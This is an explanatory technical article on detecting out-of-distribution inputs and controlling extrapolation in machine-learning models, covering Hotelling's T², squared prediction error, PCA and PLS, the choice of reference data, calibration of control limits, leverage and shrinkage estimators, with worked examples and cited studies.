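# Out-of-distribution detection and extrapolation control for machine-learning models

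## What extrapolation is and why it takes two distances to see it

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. Such a model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which training sets so that the formula fits a collection of examples. The finished formula returns an output for any input in the right format, even if the examples contained nothing like it. A model that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe will give a strength for a recipe without cement. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then fed it random noise. On average, the network gave the digit it chose a probability of 91%.

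Extrapolation control is the related task of keeping people and optimisation algorithms from relying on a model at out-of-distribution inputs. Detecting these inputs and controlling extrapolation both have a long history outside machine learning. Process engineers do both in statistical process monitoring, and chemists refer to a model's applicability domain.

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training examples. If the examples are the patients of one hospital, it describes how often each combination of measurements occurs among that hospital's patients. Most models rely on the assumption that future inputs will come from this same distribution, which *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution. Extrapolation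 means using a model on inputs in regions where its training data are absent or very sparse.

Extrapolation and distribution change overlap, but either can occur without the other. A patient with a very rare condition may come from the same hospital as everyone else in the training data and still have measurements that hardly any training example resembles. The model must then extrapolate even though the distribution hasn't changed. An input can also come from a new distribution and still resemble the training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's internal representations of the dogs largely overlapped with those of the cats, and a distance-based detector separated the dogs from the normal images barely better than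 chance. Distance measures extrapolation, so it reveals an OOD input only if that input lands where the training data are sparse.

Researchers also distinguish covariate shift from semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of the inputs while the relation between input and correct output stays the same, as when a new camera takes darker pictures. Semantic shift introduces classes that the model has no label for. Yang and colleagues report that most OOD research aims at semantic shift because users generally want a classifier to cope with darker pictures, but that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging it can make sense to reject any deviation. Statistics computed from the inputs alone detect either kind of shift if the inputs change enough, but they cannot detect a change in the correct answers when the inputs stay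 the same.

### Four senses of "outside"

"Outside the training data" has at least four meanings, and a detector based on one can miss inputs that a detector based on another would catch. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) compares several of these meanings for models that predict a chemical's properties from its structure.

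The simplest check for extrapolation uses the range of each variable. The lowest and highest training values of every variable define a box, and any point outside it counts as extrapolation. This check takes very little computation and is easy to understand. But when variables move together in the training data, most corners of the box are empty, so a point can pass the check and still be far from any training data.

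A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training example. In two dimensions, it has the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. It cuts off the empty corners, but Sahigara and colleagues point out that it can still enclose empty regions.

Density is closest to the definition of extrapolation given above. An input is outside if the estimated concentration of training data around it falls below some cut-off, so inputs in holes in the middle of the data also count as outside. Density is hard to estimate because the number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of variables.

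In the last sense, an input is outside if its values violate the correlations among variables in the training data, even when each value is ordinary by itself. Ecologists, who apply species models from one region to another, treat this as a separate category. *Intraspecific Niche Evolution in a Drought Deciduous Shrub* (2026) applies the software ExDet to climate data. ExDet distinguishes "type 1" novelty, where a variable is outside its range, from "type 2" novelty, where every variable is in range but the combination is new.

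### Why the convex hull is little help in high dimensions

Many textbooks define interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolation as prediction outside it. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) examined this definition for data with many variables, starting from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier points tends to one if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion examples.

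A point lies outside the convex hull of the training data whenever it sticks out further than every training example in at least one direction. The number of substantially different directions grows so quickly with dimension that, in a hundred dimensions, almost every new point sticks out furthest in one of them. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) finds that the number of examples needed for the hull to contain new points also grows exponentially with dimension for other families of distributions, so the result is not specific to data drawn from a ball.

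Real data behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a pretrained network that turns each one into 512 numbers, picked 10, 20 or 30 of those numbers at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the hull of the training images.

| Images | 10 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
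| ImageNet (photographs) | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The test images came from the same collections as the training images, and nobody would call them OOD. A detector that flagged everything outside the hull would therefore flag practically every normal input. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that current models extrapolate nearly all the time and perform well anyway, so position relative to the hull is a poor guide to accuracy. Their finding doesn't settle whether inputs far from the data by some other measure are risky, and they call for better geometric definitions.

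One of their simulations suggests such a definition. When they placed data in a flat four-dimensional slice of a larger space and then enlarged the space, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside the hull did not change. That number depended on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that held the data. It did grow when the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through the added dimensions. So if measurements lie close to a flat subspace of few dimensions, it helps to find that subspace first and define "outside" relative to it.

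### Broken correlations

Cholesterol measurements illustrate why data so often lie near a flat subspace. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) fitted a linear regression to predict diabetes progression from ten variables, including total cholesterol and its two main constituents, HDL and LDL (high- and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol). They then used a prediction profiler, an interactive tool for exploring a fitted model, to find the settings with the highest predicted progression. Those settings combined high LDL with low total cholesterol.

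No such patient can exist, because total cholesterol includes LDL cholesterol. Yet a range check would have passed the result, because the tool had kept every variable within its observed range. Leverage, the distance measure of linear regression, did reveal the problem. It was 8.62 for the proposed patient, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data.

The same problem occurs in factories. *Process analysis, monitoring and diagnosis, using multivariate projection methods* (Kourti and MacGregor, 1995), a tutorial for process engineers, describes a product with two quality measurements whose correlation is 0.8. Each measurement has its own control chart, a plot over time with an upper and a lower limit. Every lot stays within the limits on both charts, but a customer complains about one lot. When the two measurements are plotted against each other, the normal lots form a narrow slanting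 ellipse, and the bad lot lies outside it.

Suppose both measurements have a standard deviation of one. A lot that is two units high on both is 2.8 units from the centre, and so is a lot that is two units high on one and two units low on the other. Because the measurements are correlated, the normal lots have a standard deviation of about 1.34 along the length of the ellipse but only 0.45 across it. The first lot is therefore 2.1 standard deviations out, which is unremarkable, while the mismatched lot is 6.3 standard deviations out.

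### One plane, two distances

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the long and short directions of a cloud of data in any number of dimensions. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure* credits Karl Pearson with the idea in 1901 and the statistician Harold Hotelling with its development in 1933. The analyst first centres the variables and usually rescales them to equal variance. The first principal component is the direction in which the data vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as variables. An input's coordinate along a component is its score on that component.

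The analyst usually keeps only the first few components, because the last ones are mostly noise. Kourti and MacGregor write that two or three are often enough to capture the predictable variation in an industrial process. Two components span a plane through the middle of the cloud, and more than two span the plane's higher-dimensional counterpart. This is the latent space, the lower-dimensional space in which the model represents its inputs.

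We can plot each patient as a point in three dimensions, with one axis each for HDL, LDL and total cholesterol. If total cholesterol were exactly HDL plus LDL, all the points would lie on one tilted plane. Other blood fats contribute a little to the total, so real patients' points lie slightly above or below that plane.

Two distances describe where a new input lies relative to the plane. The first runs within the plane, from the centre of the data to the foot of the perpendicular dropped from the input. Measured in units of the data's spread in each direction and then squared, this distance is Hotelling's T². The second is the length of the perpendicular, and its square is the squared prediction error (SPE), often called Q. The perpendicular is the part of the input that is lost when the input is rebuilt from its scores.

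Because the two lengths are at right angles, either can grow while the other stays at zero. If HDL, LDL and the total all rise from the average patient's values in agreement with one another, the point moves outwards along the plane, and T² grows without limit while SPE stays at zero. If the point instead leaves the plane at a right angle, with HDL and LDL rising and the total falling, SPE grows and T² stays at zero. A monitor that tracked only one statistic would therefore miss one class of unusual inputs, however large the deviation.

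The two distances also tend to mean different things. A large T² with a small SPE indicates a familiar pattern carried to an extreme, such as a patient with very high cholesterol of every kind. A large SPE indicates that a relation among the variables no longer holds. Kourti and MacGregor associate it with events of a type that never occurred in the reference data, the normal records the engineer used to build the PCA model. A failed sensor is a plausible cause, since its reading stops varying with the others.

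A single T² distance that includes every component responds to broken correlations, as the ellipse showed. But it divides each squared score by the variance of its component, which is tiny for the last components. Kourti and MacGregor warn that slight, harmless deviations in those directions then set off alarms. If one variable is an exact sum of others, the variance is zero and T² is undefined. Using two distances avoids dividing by these variances. The first scales the scores in the plane by their spread, and the second measures whatever is left over without rescaling it.

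Splitting the distance into T² and SPE assumes that the data form one roughly elliptical cloud around a flat subspace. If they form two separate clusters, a point in the empty gap between them may lie at the centre of that subspace, where both T² and SPE are small. Such a point is outside the data in the density sense but not in the correlation sense, so only a density or nearest-neighbour method would flag it. Ash and colleagues, who use distances of this family, leave extrapolation between clusters to future work.

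### How to count a detector's errors

A detector compares its statistic with a control limit and flags every input above the limit. Its false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, and its detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags. Raising the limit lowers both. The share of alarms that are real depends on both rates and on how common OOD inputs are. If a detector has a 5% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, and one input in a thousand is OOD, then out of 100,000 inputs it will flag 90 of the 100 OOD inputs and 4,995 of the 99,900 normal ones.

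To compare detectors without choosing a limit, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false alarm rate as the limit varies. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it more intuitively. In terms of distance, it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier gave noise a probability of 91%, but that probability still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because real digits usually received even higher values.

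The other common figure is FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which class is called positive. Many OOD papers count normal inputs as positive, as *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) does explicitly. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal inputs, which an engineer would call the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. Other papers count OOD inputs as positive, which makes FPR95 the false alarm rate at a 95% detection rate. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without saying so.

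FPR95 can change greatly depending on which class is treated as positive. Suppose a statistic follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs, and another with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on OOD inputs. FPR95 is 43% with normal inputs as the positive class and 90% with OOD inputs as the positive class. The AUROC is 81% either way.

### Two lineages

The older line of work began with the testing of bombsights during the Second World War, to which Hotelling applied his 1931 extension of Student's t-test to several variables. He published this work in 1947, and it became the starting point of multivariate quality control. *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951) explains the reasoning. Bombs miss by more to the side than along the line of flight, so normal drops form an ellipse around the target. Of all regions that accept,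 say, 99% of normal bombs, the ellipse has the smallest area, and when nobody knows how defective bombs will scatter, the smallest region is likely to accept the fewest of them. Hotelling also notes that P. C. Mahalanobis had used a multiple of the same statistic as a "distance" between groups of people in India, and machine learning adopted the name Mahalanobis distance. In *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, Jackson and Mudholkar (1979) developed a test for the residual, the leftover part of a single observation. By 1995 Kourti and MacGregor recommended using a T² chart and an SPE chart together.

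Machine-learning researchers came to the problem much later, and mostly with different methods. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with the practice of testing detectors on images from a different dataset. Their baseline, presented at a conference in 2017, doesn't measure distance. It flags an input when the classifier's highest class probability is low. It separated small photographs of objects from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%, but newspaper text from weblogs with only 61%. Their paper also tests a detector based on how well a network can reconstruct its input, which is essentially SPE under another name. Li and colleagues report that in 2018 Lee and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance among a network's internal features. Researchers in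 industrial monitoring now borrow from machine learning too. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) uses Hendrycks and Gimpel's class probability as a monitoring statistic for industrial faults.

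## Choosing the reference data and the representation

T² and SPE both measure how far an input lies from the reference data. Before computing either one, an engineer must choose the reference records and the space in which to measure distance.

### Which records count as normal

The choice of reference data depends on what an alarm should mean. If a user wants to know whether a model is extrapolating, all of its training data belong in the reference, including records of spoiled batches, because the model learned from those too. If an engineer wants to know whether a factory is running well, only records from good operation belong there. Another spoiled batch would then set off the alarm, even though the model may predict its quality accurately. A middle course is to use the training data without clearly abnormal records, such as those with sensor faults or typing errors.

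The reference must also include the ordinary variation expected during monitoring. Rodionova, Kucheryavskiy and Pomerantsev (2021), in *Efficient tools for principal component analysis of complex data*, measured 50 tablets with a handheld near-infrared spectrometer, which records how strongly a tablet reflects each wavelength, and fitted PCA to the spectra. Spectra taken with the same instrument on another day fitted the model well. Spectra from a second instrument of the same brand all had larger residuals, although a plot of their scores showed nothing unusual. The tablets were the same, so an operator would probably regard alarms on these spectra as false. The operator could avoid them by including spectra from both instruments in the reference, or by correcting the second instrument's readings to match the first's before checking them.

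### Phase I and Phase II

Statistical process monitoring has two phases. In Phase I, engineers collect past records, remove the faulty ones, estimate the model and set the control limits. In Phase II, they use the fixed model and limits to judge new inputs as they arrive.

Cleaning the reference data often takes several rounds. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with 20 subgroups of four measurements each and two correlated quality characteristics. The first T² chart flags subgroups 10 and 20, which look ordinary on either characteristic alone. After the analyst removes them and re-estimates the mean and covariance, subgroup 6 also crosses the limit. The first two had distorted the estimates enough to hide it. Removing all three reduces the area of the control ellipse by about a fifth. The chapter recommends looking for the cause of each signal, since removing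 a subgroup makes sense only if the same fault can be avoided in future.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured how too little and too much cleaning of the reference data affect a detector. Their normal inputs were small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and their outliers came from six other image collections. They aimed for a false alarm rate of 1% and made 5% of the reference images outliers. When they left these outliers in, the limit came out too high, so only 0.4% of normal images set off an alarm and the detector found about half as many outliers as it did with a clean reference set.

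Deleting the 5% of images with the highest scores also removed some normal images, which made the limit too low rather than too high and raised the false alarm rate to 3.6%. Labeling the 50 highest-scoring images by hand and deleting only the true outliers worked much better. The false alarm rate was then 0.8%, and the detector found 79% more outliers than without cleaning. These results depend on outliers usually scoring higher than normal inputs. If outliers score lower, leaving them in can raise the false alarm rate instead of lowering it.

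### Why the limits need their own data

Distances computed on the fitting data are too small, because each record shifts the estimated mean towards itself and increases the estimated variance in its own direction. A new record at the same point would have a larger distance. SPE is also too small on the fitting data, because PCA chooses the components that minimise the total squared residual on those records.

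The effect is large when there are few records and many variables. For 30 normally distributed records of ten variables, the formulas in *Multivariate Control Charts* give a 5% limit for T² of about 16 for the fitting records and about 35 for new ones. Applying the lower limit to new inputs from the same distribution would cause false alarms on about 45% of them. The effect also makes outliers in the fitting data harder to detect, because the T² of a record used to compute the mean and covariance cannot exceed 28, however extreme the record is.

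These formulas assume normally distributed data. The engineer can avoid that assumption by setting the limits from a calibration set, which consists of records of normal operation that are kept out of fitting and used only for this purpose. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (Centofanti, 2025) gives an example that uses carbon dioxide emissions, speed and wind data from a passenger and car ferry. Of 144 past voyages, 104 were used to estimate the model and 40 to set the limits. Phase II, the monitoring phase, covered another 50 voyages.

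Splitting the data can leave too few calibration inputs to guarantee a low false alarm rate. With 50 calibration inputs, a new normal input will score higher than all of them about 2% of the time (1 in 51). If the threshold depends only on how the calibration inputs rank, guaranteeing a 1% rate requires at least 99 of them. When Bashari and colleagues labelled 50 randomly chosen images and calibrated on the normal ones, the detector found no outliers at the 1% target.

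If data are too scarce to split, the engineer can refit the model with one record left out at a time and use each refitted model to compute the omitted record's distances. In *The effect of the size of the training set*, Ramaker, van Sprang and colleagues (2004) found in simulations that false alarm rates become worrying when the training set is small, and that this leave-one-out procedure solves part of the problem.

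### What each representation can reveal

Raw inputs are the simplest space to measure in, but T² requires inverting the covariance matrix. With 80 spectra of 200 wavelengths each, that matrix has no inverse. PCA avoids the problem by keeping only the first few components. But PCA doesn't use the values the model is supposed to predict, so a variable that varies little but matters a great deal to the prediction may fall outside the plane, where only SPE responds to it.

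Partial least squares (PLS) uses the output to choose its directions. The first PLS component is the direction whose scores have the greatest covariance with the output. Suppose one input varies a lot but is unrelated to the output, while a second input, uncorrelated with the first, varies little but determines the output. Without rescaling, the first PCA component follows the first input and the first PLS component follows the second. Changes in the first input then don't affect T² computed from that single PLS score, but they do affect SPE. This division is useful for extrapolation control because T² covers the directions that the prediction depends on.

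A neural network's penultimate layer, the last one before its outputs, is also a representation shaped by the prediction task. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) describes how, in a trained classifier, the features of normal inputs form clusters by class, while those of OOD inputs tend to lie away from these clusters. But the layer doesn't provide a residual in the original input space. An engineer can fit PCA to the features and compute SPE, but statistics computed from the features can't recover information that earlier layers discarded.

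Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that this loss is systematic when all the training images are of one kind. A classifier of tissue slides is never trained to distinguish slides from other pictures, so its training does not favor keeping the features that mark an image as a slide. To test this, they fine-tuned (further trained) DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images, on narrow datasets such as satellite images, food and leaf diseases. They held out a third of the classes in each dataset as OOD inputs from the same domain, and used digits, street numbers and other unrelated pictures as OOD inputs from other domains. The table gives the AUROC averaged over ten datasets.

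| Features and detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen features, nearest neighbours | 65% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned features, nearest neighbours | 76% | 91% |
| Fine-tuned features, Mahalanobis distance | 76% | 93% |
| Frozen-feature filter, then Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned features | 76% | 99% |

Fine-tuning made the network better at detecting new classes but worse at detecting images unrelated to the task. The combination in the last row first rejects images whose frozen features are far from those of the training images, then applies the fine-tuned detector to the rest. It kept nearly all of the fine-tuned network's advantage on new classes and of the frozen features' advantage on unrelated images. The paper's theorem predicts that an ideally compressed representation loses all information about the domain. An AUROC above 90% shows that real networks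 lose only part of it, but that score is still low for a detector that should hardly ever confuse a satellite image with a handwritten digit.

Training without labels can instead discard the information that distinguishes the labels. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that if the training task needs only information unrelated to the labels, an ideally compressed representation retains nothing about them. In their example, a network trained on unlabelled pictures of faces learned features that depended little on the eyebrows and mouth, so a detector using those features could not recognise unfamiliar facial expressions.

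Autoencoders share this weakness. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. It can fit a curved surface, whereas PCA can fit only a flat one, and it provides both a distance within the code and a residual. But *Domain Feature Collapse* points out that the network may rebuild an unfamiliar class from the same domain about as well as a familiar one.

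Selecting the best features after training is difficult too. Li and colleagues took four networks trained on ImageNet and used the OOD images themselves to choose which principal components of the features to keep. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but the components that worked best for one OOD dataset made the detector worse on others. In practice, nobody has the OOD inputs in advance.

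### Scaling and the number of components

PCA and SPE depend on the units of measurement. Recording a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million, and the first component may then follow that length. Rescaling the variables to equal variance prevents this, but the engineer must then centre and rescale new inputs with the means and standard deviations of the reference data. T² over all the components is the same in any units.

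Scaling each record by its own values removes information. Rodionova and colleagues subtract each spectrum's mean and divide by its standard deviation, a common correction for differences in how tablets scatter light. After this step, neither T² nor SPE can detect a fault that only raises or lowers the whole spectrum.

The number of components determines which changes appear in T² and which in SPE. Too few components leave predictable variation in the residual, while too many add noise to T². Ramaker and colleagues found that choosing the wrong number can seriously distort the false alarm rate.

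The most common rule is to keep enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Centofanti gives the usual range as 70–90%, while Zhang, Zhou and Chen (2020), in *Monitoring multimode processes*, use 95%. Such rules can mislead. In a set of 75 olive spectra, the first two components explain about 93% of the variance, but Rodionova and colleagues consider four or five the right number. Russo, Li and Villez, in *Automated model selection in principal component analysis*, write that the choice often still depends on a mix of guiding principles, experience and process knowledge.

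The degrees-of-freedom plot in the tutorial by Rodionova and colleagues uses the way SPE varies among the reference records. If the residual is pure noise spread over many wavelengths, each record's SPE is a sum of many independent squares, and such sums vary little relative to their mean. If a pattern remains in the residual, a few terms dominate the sum and SPE varies widely. The effective number of independent terms, called the degrees of freedom, is approximately

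N = 2 × (mean of SPE)² / (variance of SPE).

The analyst computes N for one component, two components and so on, and looks for a jump.

Rodionova and colleagues demonstrated the plot on 100 simulated spectra, 80 for training and 20 for testing. They built the spectra from six patterns found in real tablets and, by their account, added enough noise to mask the last two. N was 2 with four components and 185 with five. They take four, the last number before the jump, as correct. The plot alone could also support five, because the residual becomes noise there, so the test spectra are better evidence. The number of test spectra that crossed each limit was about what theory predicts with four components, but not with five. The training spectra fitted well with either.

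### Robust estimates

The same simulation shows how outliers distort the estimates. Rodionova and colleagues contaminated the 80 training spectra with six moderate outliers and tried to detect them using a "full distance" that combines T² and SPE. With classical estimates, which use the mean and variance of the distances, they missed some of the outliers because the outliers had inflated the detection limit. They detected all six with robust estimates, which use the median and the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values), statistics that a few extreme values hardly affect.

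The robust version also found four "extreme" spectra, the 5% of 80 expected to cross the ordinary limit by chance. They belong in the reference data, because deleting them would repeat the mistake of the blind trimming that produced too many false alarms on photographs.

A large gap between the classical and robust values of N is a warning sign. With the six outliers present, the classical N showed no clear jump at any number of components up to seven, while the robust N was already rising after two. Neither indicated four components, so the tutorial recommends removing outliers before choosing the number of components. The methods also differed on real data from 71 Grignolino wines, where the classical method found no outliers and the robust method found three.

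This robust step applies only to the distribution of the distances, and ordinary PCA still determines the components. A strong enough outlier can pull a component towards itself, which leaves it with a small residual. Finding six moderate outliers in one simulation doesn't rule out this failure.

### Several operating modes

Many processes have more than one normal state. A factory may change its raw material or product specification, and Zhang and colleagues note that each operating mode can have its own mean and correlations. Pooling the modes makes the estimated spread too wide. Suppose a variable has a standard deviation of 1 in each of two equally common modes, with means of −10 and +10. The pooled standard deviation is about 10, so a reading of 15 is only about 1.5 standard deviations from the pooled mean, even though it is five standard deviations from the mean of the nearer mode.

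One remedy is to standardise each input against its nearest reference records, which makes the modes look alike so one model can cover them all. Another is to identify the mode and apply a model fitted to that mode alone, but this needs data from every mode in advance and fails if it identifies the wrong one. Classifiers have a similar structure, with one cluster per class, so the Mahalanobis detector that Li and colleagues tested measures the distance to the nearest class mean.

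New modes may also appear one after another. If an engineer refits PCA to the latest mode alone, the model loses its fit to the earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues penalize moving the components away from their previous directions, most heavily where a change would do the most damage to the earlier model. The engineer then doesn't have to store the old data. The modes must be similar for this method to work, so a plant with very different modes still needs separate models.

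### "In distribution" for pretrained models

The training data of large pretrained models is often unsuitable as reference data. OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on such a broad collection that almost any ordinary photograph resembles something in it. Many developers also keep their training data secret, so users cannot compare new inputs with it.

In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) define "in distribution" by the task, so an image is in distribution if it belongs to one of the classes the user names. A picture of a dog is OOD when the classes are "cat" and "truck", however many dogs CLIP saw in training, although earlier exposure to a benchmark's OOD images does complicate testing. Under this definition, a detector can work without reference images by comparing each picture with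 the class names. It can also work with only a few labelled examples.

Class names help detect only semantic shift. A badly blurred picture of a cat still belongs to the class "cat", and a model that predicts the strength of concrete has no classes. To use distances with a pretrained network, an engineer must use the frozen network to compute features for a sample of the task's normal inputs. That sample is then the reference, regardless of the data used to pretrain the network.

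The frozen-feature filter in *Domain Feature Collapse* compares each image with its 50 nearest training images and sets the limit so that 99% of the training images pass. A good network does not make up for a poor sample. The filter performed badly on a collection of rock photographs because outliers, including a picture of a marble countertop, pushed the limit too far out. Lowering the share that had to pass to 98% nearly halved the filter's FPR95 on images from other domains.

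## Measuring distance within the latent space

T², the scaled squared distance from the centre of the reference data, has the formula

T² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m).

Here x is the input, written as a column of numbers, and m is the mean of the reference records. S is their covariance matrix, with the variance of each variable on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of variables elsewhere. If the variables are uncorrelated, T² is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by the variance of that variable. Multiplying by the inverse matrix S⁻¹ extends this scaling to correlated variables.

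### Two inputs at the same ordinary distance

Suppose two variables both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For an input with values a and b, the formula becomes

T² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean. But T² is 0.2/0.19, or about 1.05, for (1, 1) and 3.8/0.19, or 20, for (1, −1). If the data follow a normal distribution, about 59% of inputs drawn from it have a larger T² than (1, 1), and only about one in 22,000 has a larger T² than (1, −1).

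The reason is easier to see from the principal components. With p variables, T² also equals

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + t_p²/λ_p,

where each t is the input's score on a component and each λ is the variance of the reference scores on that component, which is an eigenvalue of S. In the example, the first component runs along the line where both variables rise together and has an eigenvalue of 1.9. The second runs at right angles to it and has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Both inputs have a squared distance of 2, but (1, 1) lies entirely along the first component and (1, −1) entirely along the second. The results are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1.

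If an engineer keeps only the first few components, the sum for T² includes only those components. With one component, T² for (1, −1) drops from 20 to 0, and the deviation appears as an SPE of 2 instead. The same sum gives T² for PLS, because PLS scores are also uncorrelated in the reference data.

### Leverage

In linear regression, T² has a direct connection to the uncertainty of a prediction. Let X be the table of training data, with a row for each record, a column for each variable and a column of ones for the intercept. The leverage of an input x, which also starts with a one, is

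h = xᵀ (XᵀX)⁻¹ x.

If the noise in the output has variance σ², the variance of the fitted value at x is σ²h. For n training records, leverage and T² are related by

h = 1/n + T²/(n − 1).

Leverage and T² therefore rank inputs in the same order. With about 290 training patients, the leverage of 8.62 for Ash and colleagues' impossible diabetes patient corresponds to a T² of roughly 2,500, and the training maximum of 0.18 corresponds to about 50. For the impossible patient, the standard error of the fitted value is 2.9 times the standard deviation of the noise, compared with at most 0.42 times for the training patients.

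Even this standard error assumes that the linear relation still holds at the new input. For other kinds of model, T² can be computed from the inputs, but it does not give the variance of the prediction. Ash and colleagues therefore use leverage for linear regression and treat T² for other models only as a measure of distance from the data.

### More variables than records

The formula for T² fails when there are at least as many variables as records. With n records, the covariance matrix S has at most n − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so the sum over components would divide by zero. Leaving out the components with zero variance, which is equivalent to using a pseudo-inverse of S, avoids this. But every training record then has the same T², (n − 1)²/n, which is the largest value a training record can have. The training distances therefore give no information about how much normal inputs vary.

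Besides keeping only a few principal components, an engineer can shrink the covariance matrix towards a simpler one. Ash and colleagues use an estimator that Schäfer and Strimmer developed in 2005 for genomics, where a study may measure thousands of genes in a few dozen samples. It is a weighted average,

S* = (1 − w) S + w D,

where D keeps the variances from S and sets all covariances to zero. Shrinkage leaves every variance as it was and multiplies every covariance by 1 − w. As long as w is above zero and every variable varies, S* has an inverse. Ash and colleagues call the distance computed with S* the Regularized T².

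Schäfer and Strimmer derived a formula for the weight w that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate. The formula divides the total sampling variance of the covariances by the sum of their squares, so the weight is large when the covariances are small compared with their noise. With few records, apparent correlations may be due to chance, and the formula discounts them heavily.

In the two-variable example, a weight of 0.3 would reduce the correlation from 0.9 to 0.63. T² for (1, −1) would fall from 20 to 5.4, while T² for (1, 1) would rise only from 1.05 to 1.23. The ellipse becomes rounder, so the detector penalizes broken correlations less. Ash and colleagues consider this sensible when there is little evidence that the correlations are real. Shrinkage also raises the smallest eigenvalue, here from 0.1 to 0.37, which makes T² less sensitive to slight deviations in directions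 where the data hardly vary.

Ash and colleagues keep records with missing values and estimate each covariance from all the records that contain both variables. A matrix assembled this way can have negative eigenvalues, which would make some squared distances negative, though shrinkage makes this less likely.

### How well Regularized T² detects broken correlations

Ash and colleagues tested the method on simulated data. They generated normally distributed records that lay close to a subspace of a chosen rank (number of dimensions). They picked the two most strongly correlated variables and moved a test point in steps from the centre of the data towards a corner of the observed range, so that it increasingly violated the correlation. A step counted as extrapolation if its T², computed from the true covariance matrix, was in the top 5% for normal inputs. The detector instead estimated the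 covariance matrix and its limit from a sample. They repeated each setting 100 times.

The false alarm rate stayed below 5% in every setting, but the detection rate varied a lot:

- **Sample size.** With 20 variables and a rank of 10, the detector missed many mild extrapolations, because its limit was conservative. Larger samples improved detection.
- **Number of variables.** With 100 variables and a rank of 25, the detection rate was low when there were far fewer records than variables. It again improved with more records.
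- **Rank.** For a fixed number of variables, the detector worked better when the rank was lower.
- **Categories.** When half of 20 variables were categorical, the detector still found most points that were at least moderately extrapolated. With far more variables than records, it did much worse.

These simulations test only one kind of extrapolation, a broken correlation between two variables in a single normally distributed cloud. They show that the method rarely gives false alarms on such data, but an input that passes the check may still be an extrapolation if the sample was small.

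Even with a perfectly estimated covariance matrix, more variables make a broken correlation harder to detect. Each variable adds about 1 to the average T² of normal inputs and about 2 to its variance. With two variables, T² averages 2 with a standard deviation of 2, so a fault that adds 20 raises it by 10 standard deviations. With 100 variables, T² averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14, and the same fault raises it by only 1.4 standard deviations. The problem is worse in neural networks, which often have hundreds or thousands of features.

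### Distance to the nearest class

Because a trained classifier's features cluster by class, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute a mean m_c for each class c and use the distance to the nearest one:

M(x) = min over c of (f(x) − m_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f(x) − m_c).

Here f(x) is the vector of the input's features, and S is the average within-class covariance matrix. All classes share S because there is rarely enough data to estimate a separate matrix for each. For example, ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, but ResNet-50, a common network, has 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from one class would have no inverse.

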